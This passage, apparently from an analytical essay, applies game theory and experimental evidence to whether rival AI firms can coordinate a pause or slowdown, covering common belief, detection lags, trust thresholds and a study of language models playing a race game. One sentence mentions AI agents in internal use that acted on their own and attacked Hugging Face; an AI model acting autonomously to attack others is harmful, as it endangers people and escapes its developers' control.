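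If AI leaders keep disagreeing publicly by tens of percentage points, then either they don't believe each other's figures or they don't have a common prior. The second seems likely, because people who have read the same research assess the risk very differently. In that case these limits do not apply. Open disagreement still doesn't rule out restraint, because Morris's results linking common p-belief to equilibrium hold without a common prior.

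### When each firm has its own estimate

AI firms mostly learn about danger separately, by testing their own models, and each ends up with a slightly inaccurate estimate. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) were the first to study global games, in which each player sees the true situation with a small private error. Morris and Shin extended the theory to many players.

In the running example, suppose each firm holds back if its estimate of x, the danger, is above some cutoff. A firm whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether its rival's is higher or lower, so it is 50% sure that the rival will hold back. It must also be indifferent between restraint and racing, or the cutoff would be somewhere else. The required belief at the cutoff is therefore one half:

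(3.5 − 4x) / (10x) = 1/2

This gives 3.5 = 9x, so the cutoff is about 39%.

No other pattern of behavior survives if both firms reason it through. A firm with an estimate below 25% races whatever it expects its rival to do. Suppose estimates are typically off by one percentage point. A firm at 26% is then only about 76% sure that its rival is above 25%, and it would need to be 95% sure to hold back, so it races too. This first round of reasoning raises the upper limit of the racing zone to about 27%, the next raises it to about 28%, and the process stops only where the confidence a firm needs to hold back has fallen to 50%. A similar process works downward from 87.5%, above which a firm holds back even if it is sure its rival is racing. The two processes meet at about 39%.

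When the danger is between 25% and 39%, restraint is an equilibrium if both firms know the danger exactly and know that they both do, but not if each knows it almost exactly. Suppose both firms estimate 35%, again with errors of about a point. The required belief, p, is 60%. Both are practically certain that the danger is above 30%. By Morris and Shin's formula, both are at least 60% sure of it, at least 60% sure that both are, and so on for fourteen rounds, but not for a fifteenth. Each round needs an estimate about a third of a point higher than the one before. More accurate estimates allow more rounds, but always a finite number. If p is one half or less, later rounds don't need higher estimates, so the chain never ends. In *Common p-Belief*, Kajii and Morris (1997) find that the chain also ends for p above one half when the errors have a fixed maximum size, so this result doesn't depend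 on occasional large errors.

With four firms, the cutoff is higher. A firm at the cutoff is equally likely to hold any rank among the four estimates, so there is a 25% chance that all three rivals' estimates are above its own. If one firm racing is enough to spoil restraint, holding back is worthwhile only once a 25% chance that all three rivals do the same is enough to justify it, which happens at a danger of about 54%.

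*Review on Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2018) presents a theorem by Kajii and Morris that gives the same boundary without assuming any particular kind of error. If the firms' required beliefs add up to less than 100%, anything nearly certain to be true is also nearly always common belief at the levels they need. If the total is 100% or more, there is no such guarantee, and the email game is an example of how restraint can fail. The rule also covers firms with different required beliefs. If one firm puts the danger at 50% and the other at 30%, they need beliefs of 30% and 77% respectively. These total 107%, so small doubts could undo restraint. If the second firm raised its estimate of the danger to 35%, the total would fall to 90%. Slightly raising the least worried firm's estimate can therefore do more to support restraint than any number of mutual assurances.

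### What a public fact changes

A published estimate differs from a private one because each firm knows that its rival has seen it too. Suppose a respected body publishes an estimate of 35%, matching the private estimates of the two firms, which are typically off by about one point. If published estimates are typically off by three points, each firm relies mostly on its own estimate and both still race. If they are typically off by two, Morris and Shin's method gives an equilibrium in which each firm holds back when its overall estimate is above about 26%, so restraint at 35% is possible again.

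The published figure is less accurate than what each firm already knew, but it helps because it makes each firm surer of what the other thinks. A reassuring published figure can have the opposite effect, leading a privately worried firm to race because it now believes its rival is not worried. Morris and Shin find that where people need to coordinate, public news changes behavior more than equally informative private news does. They cite Chwe (1998) on the Super Bowl, where advertisers pay unusually high prices per viewer. These advertisers tend to sell products that people want more if others buy them too, such as the Apple Macintosh, rather than products like batteries.

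On 12 September, each of the four leaders could see what the others had posted and knew that the others could see it too. But the leaders had only expressed support for a direction. For restraint to hold between 25% and 39%, the firms need something close to a public fact about the danger itself or about what each firm is doing.

They can't easily supply it by announcing their own estimates. A firm that intends to race has a reason to exaggerate the danger, because its prize, before allowing for disaster, is 14 if its rival holds back and 8 if its rival races. Morris and Shin, drawing on work by Baliga and Morris, explain that this kind of incentive rules out fully honest announcements, though partly informative ones may still be possible.

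Private messages can work better if a third party sends them. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) changes Rubinstein's game so that a mediator informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. In the running example, with a danger of 30%, the failure rate must be below about 23%, which ordinary email easily achieves. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result still holds when more than two players meet publicly but never all together, so a series of meetings that each leave somebody out might not be enough for four AI firms.

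### Do real firms reason like this?

A strong objection to the email game is that nobody at an AI company is likely to reason to the fifteenth round. If one firm stops calculating sooner and the other knows it, both can hold back most of the time. Suppose Birch holds back once it has received five messages. If Alder knows this, it can safely hold back after its fifth confirmation. When the danger is 30%, the exchange gets that far about nine times in ten.

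The objection is weaker against the 39% cutoff. Morris and Shin point out that a firm would make the same choices by following a much simpler rule, which is to estimate the danger, assume the rival is equally likely to hold back or race, and do whatever is best given those odds. A chief executive with no idea what a rival will do might well think like that. But an executive with good evidence about the rival should use it instead of assuming even odds, and then the cutoff no longer describes what the firm will do.

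More seriously, the result depends on who knows what. Morris and Shin acknowledge that the theory assumes common knowledge of how accurate everyone's estimates are, which is hard to defend literally when the purpose was to stop assuming common knowledge of the danger. Carlsson and van Damme proved that the exact pattern of small errors doesn't affect the outcome for two players with two choices each, but it can when there are more players and they differ from one another. Morris and Shin describe a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones, in which the outcome depends on how good the large trader's information is compared with everyone else's. The AI industry has a few firms with very unequal computing power and inside knowledge, so its cutoff could be far from the cutoff for identical firms, depending on which firm has the best evidence about the danger.

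## Adding distrust and delayed detection

So far each firm has chosen once, without seeing what its rival does. Real firms can watch each other and respond, usually after a delay. They may also suspect that a rival is a committed racer, one that would never stop, whatever they did. Bessent put China in that category when he said the Chinese won't pause.

Distrust of this kind limits how confident a firm can be that its rival will show restraint. In the running example, the required belief at a danger of 40% is 47.5%. A firm that sees a 60% chance that its rival is a committed racer can't be more than 40% confident, so it races. At a danger of 30%, where the required belief is 77%, even a 25% chance of a committed racer rules out restraint.

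The effect of delay is harder to work out, because it needs a model in which time passes.

### A race in which stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that develop AI at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing AI, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. If both stop before a disaster, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

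Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and let λ be the hazard rate, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time. A firm racing alone stops once λ reaches α. If α is 0.5 and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, it stops after about 2.3 time units. When α is constant, both firms stop at exactly that point in every equilibrium. Whichever stops first knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to race on alone, so it loses nothing by going first. Under other assumptions about profit, the firms may stop somewhat earlier, but the more advanced one never stops before a monopolist would. Fudenberg and Koh note that the upper limit on when firms stop also holds for more than two firms.

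This is much more hopeful than the one-shot game, because a firm that can see what its rival is doing doesn't have to guess. But it requires that each firm learns of the other's moves instantly and is certain the other is not a committed racer.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose instead that a firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay. The detection rate, ω, is one divided by the average delay, so a rate of 0.5 means an average delay of two time units. Until the rival detects the stop, its progress reduces the profit of the firm that stopped, and the danger continues.

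Fudenberg and Koh hold the hazard rate constant at a level above α, so that each firm would rather stop if the other did. Their result also depends on β, the rate at which a rival's progress erodes a firm's profit, and r, the discount rate, which measures how much less the firm values later profits than earlier ones. If the detection rate is below rα / (λ − α + β), racing forever is an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped first would suffer for too long before its rival followed. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, so slow detection makes disaster possible but not inevitable.

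The paper's charts use r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. With these values, the minimum detection rate is 1/15, or an average delay of 15 time units.

If detection is faster than the minimum, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but not always promptly. The second to stop ends up with the better technology, so each firm may try to outlast the other. By doing so, a firm gains at most the progress it makes before it learns that its rival has stopped. Halving the detection delay therefore roughly halves how far the firms can be expected to overshoot.

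### How much trust a stop requires

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be a committed racer, and that its rival can't tell. A firm's trust is the probability it gives to its rival not being a committed racer. How much trust a stop requires depends on the values of five possible courses of play, which the table gives in multiples of the firm's current profit per unit of time, with a detection rate of 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

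| Course of play | Formula | r = 0.1, λ = 1 | r = 0.3, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 1 / r | 10.00 | 3.33 |
| Rival stops, firm races on until it finds out | (r + ω) / (r(ω + r + λ − α)) | 5.45 | 2.96 |
| Firm stops, rival races on until it finds out | (r + ω) / (r(ω + r + λ + β)) | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| Both race forever | 1 / (r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Firm stops, rival races forever | 1 / (r + λ + β) | 0.74 | 0.87 |

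The first column of numbers uses the parameters from the charts. Suppose that, under these parameters, Alder and Birch plan to stop on the same date. Alder can keep to the plan or wait to verify, which means racing until it learns that Birch has stopped. If Birch is a committed racer, Alder gets 1.18 by waiting and 0.74 by stopping. If Birch is not, Alder gets 5.45 by waiting and 10 by stopping. Alder therefore risks 0.44 to gain 4.55 by stopping on the date. This is worthwhile if the odds that Birch is not a committed racer (the probability that it isn't, divided by the probability that it is) are at least 0.44 / 4.55, or 0.096, which is a belief of about 9%. The required belief in the one-shot game is calculated the same way, with different payoffs.

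Now suppose there is no agreed date, and Birch will stop only once it learns that Alder has. If Birch is a committed racer, Alder loses the same 0.44 by stopping first. If Birch is not, Alder gains only 2.07, because it gets 3.24 by stopping first and 1.18 if both race forever. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile for Alder if it puts the odds that Birch is not a committed racer above 0.211, a probability of about 17%.

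If trust is below 9%, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, even if neither is a committed racer, and disaster is certain. Between 9% and 17%, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria, because each firm would join a simultaneous stop but neither would stop first. Above 17%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that expected its rival to keep racing would do better to stop first.

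Even when trust is above 17%, there may be a chance that two firms race forever although neither is a committed racer, because each is waiting for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that this chance is at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds to the actual odds. That limit is 24% when trust is 30%, and 4% when trust is 50%.

A firm can trust its rival in this sense without expecting it to show restraint. Between the two thresholds, Alder could correctly believe that Birch is willing to stop, but still race because it expects Birch to race. Besides trust, the firms need something like common p-belief in a joint stop.

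### Why there is no single figure for enough trust

The thresholds of 9% and 17% are low because these parameters make racing extremely dangerous. At a hazard rate of 1, a race has a 63% chance of ending in disaster within one time unit, while a firm that stops safely gets the equivalent of ten time units' profit.

The parameters also violate the condition r > α − β, which Fudenberg and Koh state for their trust results, because r is 0.1 and α − β is 0.25. The condition ensures that profits from an endless race have a finite value even if disaster never strikes. The formulas are still finite here because the risk of disaster also reduces the value of distant profits, so they require only r + λ > α − β. The thresholds are therefore computed correctly, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover the charts that illustrate it.

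Raising only r, to 0.3, satisfies the condition and more than doubles both thresholds, to 19% and 47%. Also lowering the hazard rate to 0.6, as in the last column of the table, raises them to 64% and 90%. A firm that stops beside a committed racer now loses 0.67, while stopping on the agreed date gains only 0.37 over waiting to verify, and stopping first gains only 0.08 over racing forever. The last gain is so small because the minimum detection rate has risen to 0.43, just below the 0.5 in the example. If detection were slower than that minimum, a firm would not stop first at any level of trust.

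How much trust is enough therefore depends on how dangerous the race is and how patient the firms are. Moderate changes to these two parameters move one threshold from 9% to 64% and the other from 17% to 90%. Nobody has measured either parameter for AI firms, so any claim that the firms trust each other enough, or too little, rests on assumptions about both.

### How faster detection can undo a joint stop

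Faster detection helps in some cases but not all. It helps a firm that is willing to stop first, because its rival follows sooner. With r at 0.3 and λ at 0.6, doubling the detection rate from 0.5 to 1 lowers the trust needed to stop first from 90% to 58%.

But faster detection also makes cheating on a joint stop more attractive. A firm that waits to verify that its rival has stopped risks disaster in the meantime, and faster detection shortens the wait. Doubling the detection rate therefore raises the trust needed for a joint stop from 64% to 74%.

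A modest improvement in monitoring can make things worse, and only a large one makes them better. Two firms with 65% trust can stop together if detection takes two time units on average. If it takes between about 1.2 and 1.9, they can't, because each would rather wait to see whether the other stops, and neither trusts the other enough to stop first. Every equilibrium is then a race to disaster. If detection takes less than 1.2, one firm will stop first and the other will follow. Similarly, with the parameters from the charts and trust of about 8%, a joint stop becomes impossible once the detection rate passes 0.43, and stopping first isn't worthwhile until the rate reaches 1.79.

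When detection is very slow, with a rate below β, faster detection doesn't make a joint stop harder to sustain. In this range, a firm is tempted to delay its own stop slightly, and that temptation doesn't depend on the detection rate.

A joint stop on a fixed date therefore needs some way to discourage waiting, such as a penalty for being late, which faster monitoring won't provide. The speed of monitoring matters a great deal if one firm goes first, but even with instant detection, a firm needs 5% trust to stop first under the parameters from the charts and 27% under the second set.

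### If the danger outlasts the stop

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends when both firms stop. This fits a disaster caused by training a more powerful system, but not one caused by systems already in use. Fudenberg and Koh also work out what happens if the danger stays at the level it had reached when the firms stopped. A firm should then keep going as long as α exceeds λ′ / (r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. The growth of the danger, rather than its level, now restrains the firms.

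In the earlier example, where α is 0.5 and the hazard grows at a rate of 0.4, that fraction can never reach 0.5, so neither firm ever has a reason to stop. Adding a constant amount of danger prolongs the race because the firms have less future to protect. An AI leader who thinks existing systems have put the world in grave danger might therefore be harder to persuade to stop than one who thinks the danger lies in the next system.

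The other strong assumption is that stopping is permanent. A firm that pauses a training run can start it again, as OpenAI did with Astra. This means firms are no longer guaranteed to stop where the danger exceeds the gain, but they can now threaten each other with restarting.

### When firms can change pace

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each choose any speed from zero to one at every moment. A safety threshold, the most advanced AI that current safety research can handle, moves forward at a fixed speed g. The hazard rate is zero while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, and λ while it is above. If a firm is already above the threshold when it pauses, the danger lasts until safety research catches up.

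Pacing means moving forward exactly as fast as safety does. Suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and the hazard rate λ is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms start at the threshold and pace forever, each gets 1 / (r − g(α − β)), or 0.4 times its current profit per time unit. If both race forever, each gets 1 / (r − α + β + λ), or 1 / (2 + λ). Pacing is better for both if λ is above 0.5.

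The results depend on two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which here are 0.5 and 1.

- If the hazard rate is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Either firm could do better by racing, whatever the other did in response.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium but always racing is not. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always raced would gain by slowing down for a while.

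The last result compares only two plans. It shows that firms wouldn't stick to a plan of always racing, but it doesn't show that every other plan ends in restraint.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because pacing firms give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard rate of 0.45, which allowed only racing before, now allows only pacing.

### Why expectations decide the middle region

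At a hazard rate of 0.9, both firms would rather pace together than race together (0.40 versus 0.34). But a firm can't bring about joint pacing by slowing down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a firm that is at the safety threshold and has a lead of 0.1, which is as much progress as a racing firm makes in 0.1 time units. If it slows to the pace of safety research, its rival catches up 0.2 time units later. If the rival then races past, the leader has lost its lead and must race too. It gets 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. If the rival instead slows down on catching up, the same formulas give the leader 0.370. The leader therefore risks 0.005 to gain 0.025, so slowing down is worthwhile if it thinks the chance that its rival will also slow down is at least about one in six. That chance is small, but a leader that is sure its rival will race should race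 too.

Pacing also depends on the size of the lead. At a hazard rate of 0.9, a leader at the threshold will let its rival catch up only if its lead is below about 0.29, even if it is certain that the rival will then pace. At 0.6, the limit is about 0.04. Firms that are nearly level can therefore pace more easily than firms that are far apart. They also have to start early. At a hazard rate of 0.9, two level firms will pause to let safety catch up only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold. If they are further above it, waiting is so dangerous that they do better to race.

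Firms can also support pacing with a threat that if either ever races, both will race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard rate is no higher than the upper cutoff, this threat supports permanent pacing whenever pacing is at least as good for both firms as racing. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium, so a firm that sees its rival race would want to race too. In the middle region, the threat of mutual racing, the worse outcome, therefore makes pacing enforceable. Below the lower cutoff the threat is useless because each firm would prefer to race anyway.

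### The longest tolerable lag

A threat to resume racing deters cheating only if firms detect the cheating in time. AI companies usually use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag L. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of (1 − g)L and keeps it even after the other firm starts racing.

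With the same parameters, secret racing is worth

(1 − E) / (1.5 + λ) + E / (2 + λ), where E = e^(−(1.5 + λ)L)

The first term covers the time before the rival reacts, and the second covers the race that follows. The longest tolerable lag, L, is the one at which the two terms sum to 0.4, the value of pacing. At a hazard rate of 0.9, E must be 0.232, so L is 0.61. At 0.6, E must be 0.832, so L is only 0.09.

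| Hazard rate above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The tolerable detection lag grows sevenfold as the hazard rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If two firms disagreed about the hazard, the lag would have to be short enough for the less worried one. Even a short lag doesn't guarantee pacing, because racing together is an equilibrium at every lag.

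Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the detection lag by reporting on internal AI models. Faster detection can only help in this model, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it could undo a joint stop. This is because the firms in this model fully trust each other not to be committed racers, and a firm that cheats can expect its rival to race in response, so no firm gains by waiting to see whether its rival has really slowed down.

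The lag model assumes that an AI system is harmless until its developer deploys it. But a system in internal use might act on its own, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. If so, a firm that raced in secret would face the danger before it earned anything from the new system, which would make cheating somewhat less tempting. The firm would also expose its rivals to a danger they couldn't see.

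### How far the models apply to real firms

Both models have only two firms, with the same profit functions and the same top speed. Real developers differ in computing power, money and position, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues such differences make a deal harder to reach. More rivals would also raise the trust a firm needs in each one, as in the one-shot game. To be 64% sure that none of three independent rivals is a committed racer, a firm would have to be 86% sure about each.

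The firms in the models also know the hazard rate exactly and agree on it. Real AI leaders disagree about it, and even small private errors can rule out restraint that would be possible if everyone knew the danger. Both models also leave out false alarms, because a firm may learn the truth late but never wrongly concludes that its rival has stopped or cheated. If each firm threatens to race forever once its rival cheats, one mistaken report would end pacing permanently.

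The lag model's time units don't correspond to months or years. If one unit were a year, the tolerable lags would be about seven months at a hazard rate of 0.9 and one month at 0.6. But the discount rate of 3 would then mean firms value profits a year away at 5% of today's, which is implausibly low. If firms discount at a more ordinary rate of 0.3 a year, a unit is ten years, and the tolerable lags become about six years at a hazard rate of 0.9 and ten and a half months at 0.6. A regulator therefore can't use the model to judge whether monthly reports would be frequent enough.

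Gan's model of two countries gives its timings in months, though the numbers are illustrative. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had paused. Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a secret restart begins, the faster it would reach the leader's level. By the end of the second year, that would take only 5.74 months. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, an agreement needs a response window of at least 6.89 months, so it can hold only until month 18.9. Halving the monitoring cost extends this to month 31.8, while at double the cost the agreement can't hold even at the start. A detection delay that is harmless when a pause begins may therefore be too long a year and a half later, even if neither country has cheated.

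## What experiments show about the belief people need

Economists and psychologists have run experiments to test how confident people become when they face a choice like an AI firm's, and whether they act once they are confident enough. Calculating a firm's required belief doesn't answer either question. Most of the participants were students and online volunteers playing for small sums.

### How soon groups take a joint risk

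Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested the theory of global games on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In groups of fifteen, the students chose repeatedly between a safe option and a joint one, without talking to each other. The safe option paid a fixed 20 or 50 points. The joint option paid Y points if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. Y ranged from 10 to 90, and in most sessions at least (80 − Y) / 4 people had to join, so fewer were needed when Y was higher. In about half the sessions everyone saw Y. In the rest, each person saw a private estimate of Y that could be up to 10 points off. Students earned roughly 14 to 22 euros for a session of up to two hours.

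The joint option stands for restraint, because it pays well only if others choose it too, and the safe option stands for racing. Most people soon settled on a cutoff and chose the joint option whenever Y was above it. The table compares the average cutoff with the one global games theory predicts.

| Fixed payment | Who saw Y | Predicted cutoff | Average cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Private estimates | 41.8 | 42.0 |
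| 20 | Everyone | 44.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | Private estimates | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| 50 | Everyone | 64.0 | 52.6 |

In three of the four cases, people joined at a lower payoff than the theory predicts. Someone who gives up a certain 50 points for a chance at 52.6 has to be 95% sure that enough others will join. At the predicted cutoff of 64, they would have to be only 78% sure. Their optimism was mostly justified, since the joint option usually succeeded once Y passed about 53.

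The theory assumes that a person at the cutoff thinks any number of the others is equally likely to join. When everyone saw Y, the students behaved more as if each of the other fourteen had a 60 to 70% chance of joining, independently of the rest. Heinemann and colleagues found this fit after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. If two AI firms were as hopeful as the students and each put the chance of the other's restraint at two thirds, restraint in the running example would begin at a danger of 33%, compared with 39% in the theory. With four firms, it would begin at 50%, compared with 54%.

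Showing everyone the same Y helped only a little. The threshold for group success fell by about 2.5 points, enough to turn failure into success in about 3% of situations. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels call the differences small in the published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). This is a reason not to expect too much from a published estimate of AI danger. In theory, such an estimate can make restraint possible where it was impossible before, but these students often coordinated without seeing the same Y.

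A later paper, *Sunspots in Global Games*, describes the results as close to the theory, although the original statistical tests reject most of the theory's exact predictions. The theory did better at predicting how behavior would change with the payoffs. People required a higher payoff from the risky option before choosing it when the safe option paid more, and when success required more people.

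Groups that started with the fixed payment of 50, where about seven people were enough, later joined about 5 points sooner when the payment fell to 20 and the task became harder. Heinemann and colleagues had expected the opposite effect, and suggest that early success made people trust the group. This gives some support for starting with a modest deal that needs few participants.

No group ever settled on a cutoff that needed more than 12 of its 15 members, either. In earlier experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, which Heinemann and colleagues describe, a good outcome required everyone. Pairs achieved it, but groups of 14 to 16 never got beyond the safest and poorest outcome. Four AI firms are closer in number to a pair than to a group of fifteen, but if one racing firm can spoil restraint for all, they face the harder problem of needing everyone to take part.

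### What people do when they know what others know

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues tested beliefs about beliefs more directly in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, they ran four experiments on 1,033 people. Each participant played a butcher or a baker, who could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to make hot dogs together for a larger one. Some players knew only that conditions for working together were good. Others also knew that their partner knew this, and a third group knew that their partner knew that they knew. For the last group, a loudspeaker announced the good conditions to everyone.

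Thomas told the Harvard Gazette in *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15% of people tried to work together when they had only private knowledge, 50% when they had shared knowledge, and 85% after the loudspeaker announcement. He said the 15% rate hardly changed when the experimenters varied the payoffs or the number of players. A baker with no reason to think that the butcher knows anything should put the chance of cooperation near zero, so the payoffs should matter little. If people had been weighing a moderate chance of cooperation against the payoffs, we would expect the rate to change more.

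The 50% who tried to coordinate are harder to reconcile with the email game, in which no finite number of messages is enough for players who need to be more than half sure that the other will act. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander et al., 2020) found the same willingness in three experiments with 802 people. Participants had great difficulty seeing that shared knowledge falls short of common knowledge, and tried to coordinate with only one or two levels of shared knowledge, even when failure carried a heavy penalty. People will therefore try to coordinate with less shared belief than the theory requires, and sometimes fail as a result.

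People seem to handle many levels of belief about each other's beliefs by noticing whether an event was public, without working through the levels one by one. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) had people read stories in which, for example, two neighbors see a car crash. When the neighbors saw it together, readers were 76% confident about beliefs two levels deep and 73% confident at six levels. When asked indirectly, 63% thought a chain of any length was justified. But 23% thought so even when one neighbor had learned of the crash without the other's knowledge. An executive who made that mistake would wrongly believe that a rival knew of an understanding between them.

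Cooperation can also depend on what a partner knows about you. *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game* reports a stag hunt in which a questionnaire first sorted 234 people into low and high trusters. Low trusters paired with a high truster cooperated 63% of the time if the partner didn't know they were low trusters, and 37% of the time if both players knew both labels. Different people played the two versions, so part of the gap may be chance. The result looks much like the case in which Anthropic races because it expects OpenAI to distrust it. High trusters paired with each other cooperated 61 to 68% of the time, whatever they knew about the labels.

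Common knowledge also helps larger groups cooperate. In two studies with 4,111 people, *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game* finds that people contributed more readily to a fund with a required minimum when the minimum was common knowledge than when each person knew it only privately.

### Whether people act on their beliefs

A student who joins early may be willing to accept a worse bet than the theory predicts, or may be more optimistic that the others will join. Experimenters can't tell which from choices alone, so some also ask people what they expect.

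The best evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even when no belief about the rival would justify it in a single round, as in the running example at a danger of 20%. Suppose two firms face that danger repeatedly, a disaster wipes out only one round's payoffs, and each round has a 50% chance of being followed by another. A firm can race in every round, or hold back until its rival races and race from then on. The second plan is better if the firm is at least 44% sure that its rival has adopted it too. If the chance of another round is only 25%, the firm must be at least 80% sure.

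Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled many such experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. They found that people often failed to cooperate even when cooperation was an equilibrium. Cooperation became common only where it made sense even for someone with little confidence that their partner would cooperate. These results suggest that restraint is unlikely in a repeated game where firms must be 80% confident in each other, though it remains possible in theory.

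Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, had players state during the game how likely their partner was to cooperate. The stated beliefs were mostly accurate, though slightly too pessimistic early in games with no fixed end and too optimistic late in games with a fixed end. People who followed different strategies held different beliefs, and most strategies made sense given the beliefs of the players who used them. On this evidence, people need roughly as much confidence in their partners to cooperate as theory predicts, and the students in Frankfurt and Barcelona probably joined early because they were hopeful about one another.

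People who stated the same belief chose differently depending on whether the game had a fixed end. Predicting a firm's behavior therefore requires knowing how long it expects the contest to last, as well as how confident it is in its rival.

### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied a situation closer to an AI race. It paired online volunteers, each of whom ran an imaginary technology company. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished.

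In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

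Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

For a player choosing only between always playing safe and always playing unsafe, the payoffs determine how sure the player must be that the rival will always play safe. Over an average race of nine rounds, two safe players get 59 points each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one gets 5.4. With a maximum risk of 60%, an unsafe player expects 48.6 points against a safe rival and 27.2 against an unsafe one. Always playing safe is therefore better if the player is at least 68% sure that the rival will do the same.

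| Maximum risk | Required belief | Safe choices, from round two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None is enough | 36% |
| 60% | 68% | 44% |
| 90% | 3% | 44% |

The required belief falls from 68% to 3% between the second row and the third, but behavior is the same. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose safe more often at 90%, but found no difference. They added the 10% group later. Its players were 8 percentage points less likely to choose safe, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in choices was no longer significant after adjustment for nationality and other traits.

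People were too cautious for the theory at the lowest risk and too reckless at the highest, even when the theory allows for plans that copy the opponent's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that at 90% risk, the only equilibrium among four simple plans is to start safe and then copy, which would keep both players safe throughout. Nobody recorded the players' expectations round by round, so the reckless ones may have been sure that their rivals would be unsafe, or may never have worked out what the risk meant for their earnings.

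Players responded much more clearly to each other. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round as after a safe one. Fernández Domingos and Han also used a separate gamble to measure players' willingness to take risks, but it did not predict their choices in the race.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about a third higher for each step they trailed. This association was barely significant in one of the two full statistical models and not significant in the other. When the player had just chosen unsafe, it disappeared or reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal. The experiment doesn't establish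 that fear of falling behind leads players to choose unsafe, though the idea is plausible and fits Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the laggard is harder to bring into a pause.

Another large difference from the real case is that the risk was private. A player who expected to lose could choose unsafe without any danger, whereas an AI disaster of the kind these firms fear would also harm the company in second place and everybody else.

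### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for humans. The researchers also sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. Humans showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed two.

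Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at high risk, which is closer to the calculated thresholds than any of the human results. But the model was playing against a copy of itself, so its opponent had the same habits, and no AI firm can count on its rivals being that similar.

It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested one model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. In the models they tested for sensitivity to wording, describing the company's executive as very fond of risk instead of very cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

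The study can show how particular models respond to particular prompts, but it provides very little evidence about AI firms. Their directors have investors, lawyers and reputations to consider, and Pham and colleagues say the game leaves out most of what matters in real laboratories. The study would be more relevant if executives took strategic advice from such models, since the wording of a question might then affect the advice more than the danger did.

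### Whether students can stand in for boards

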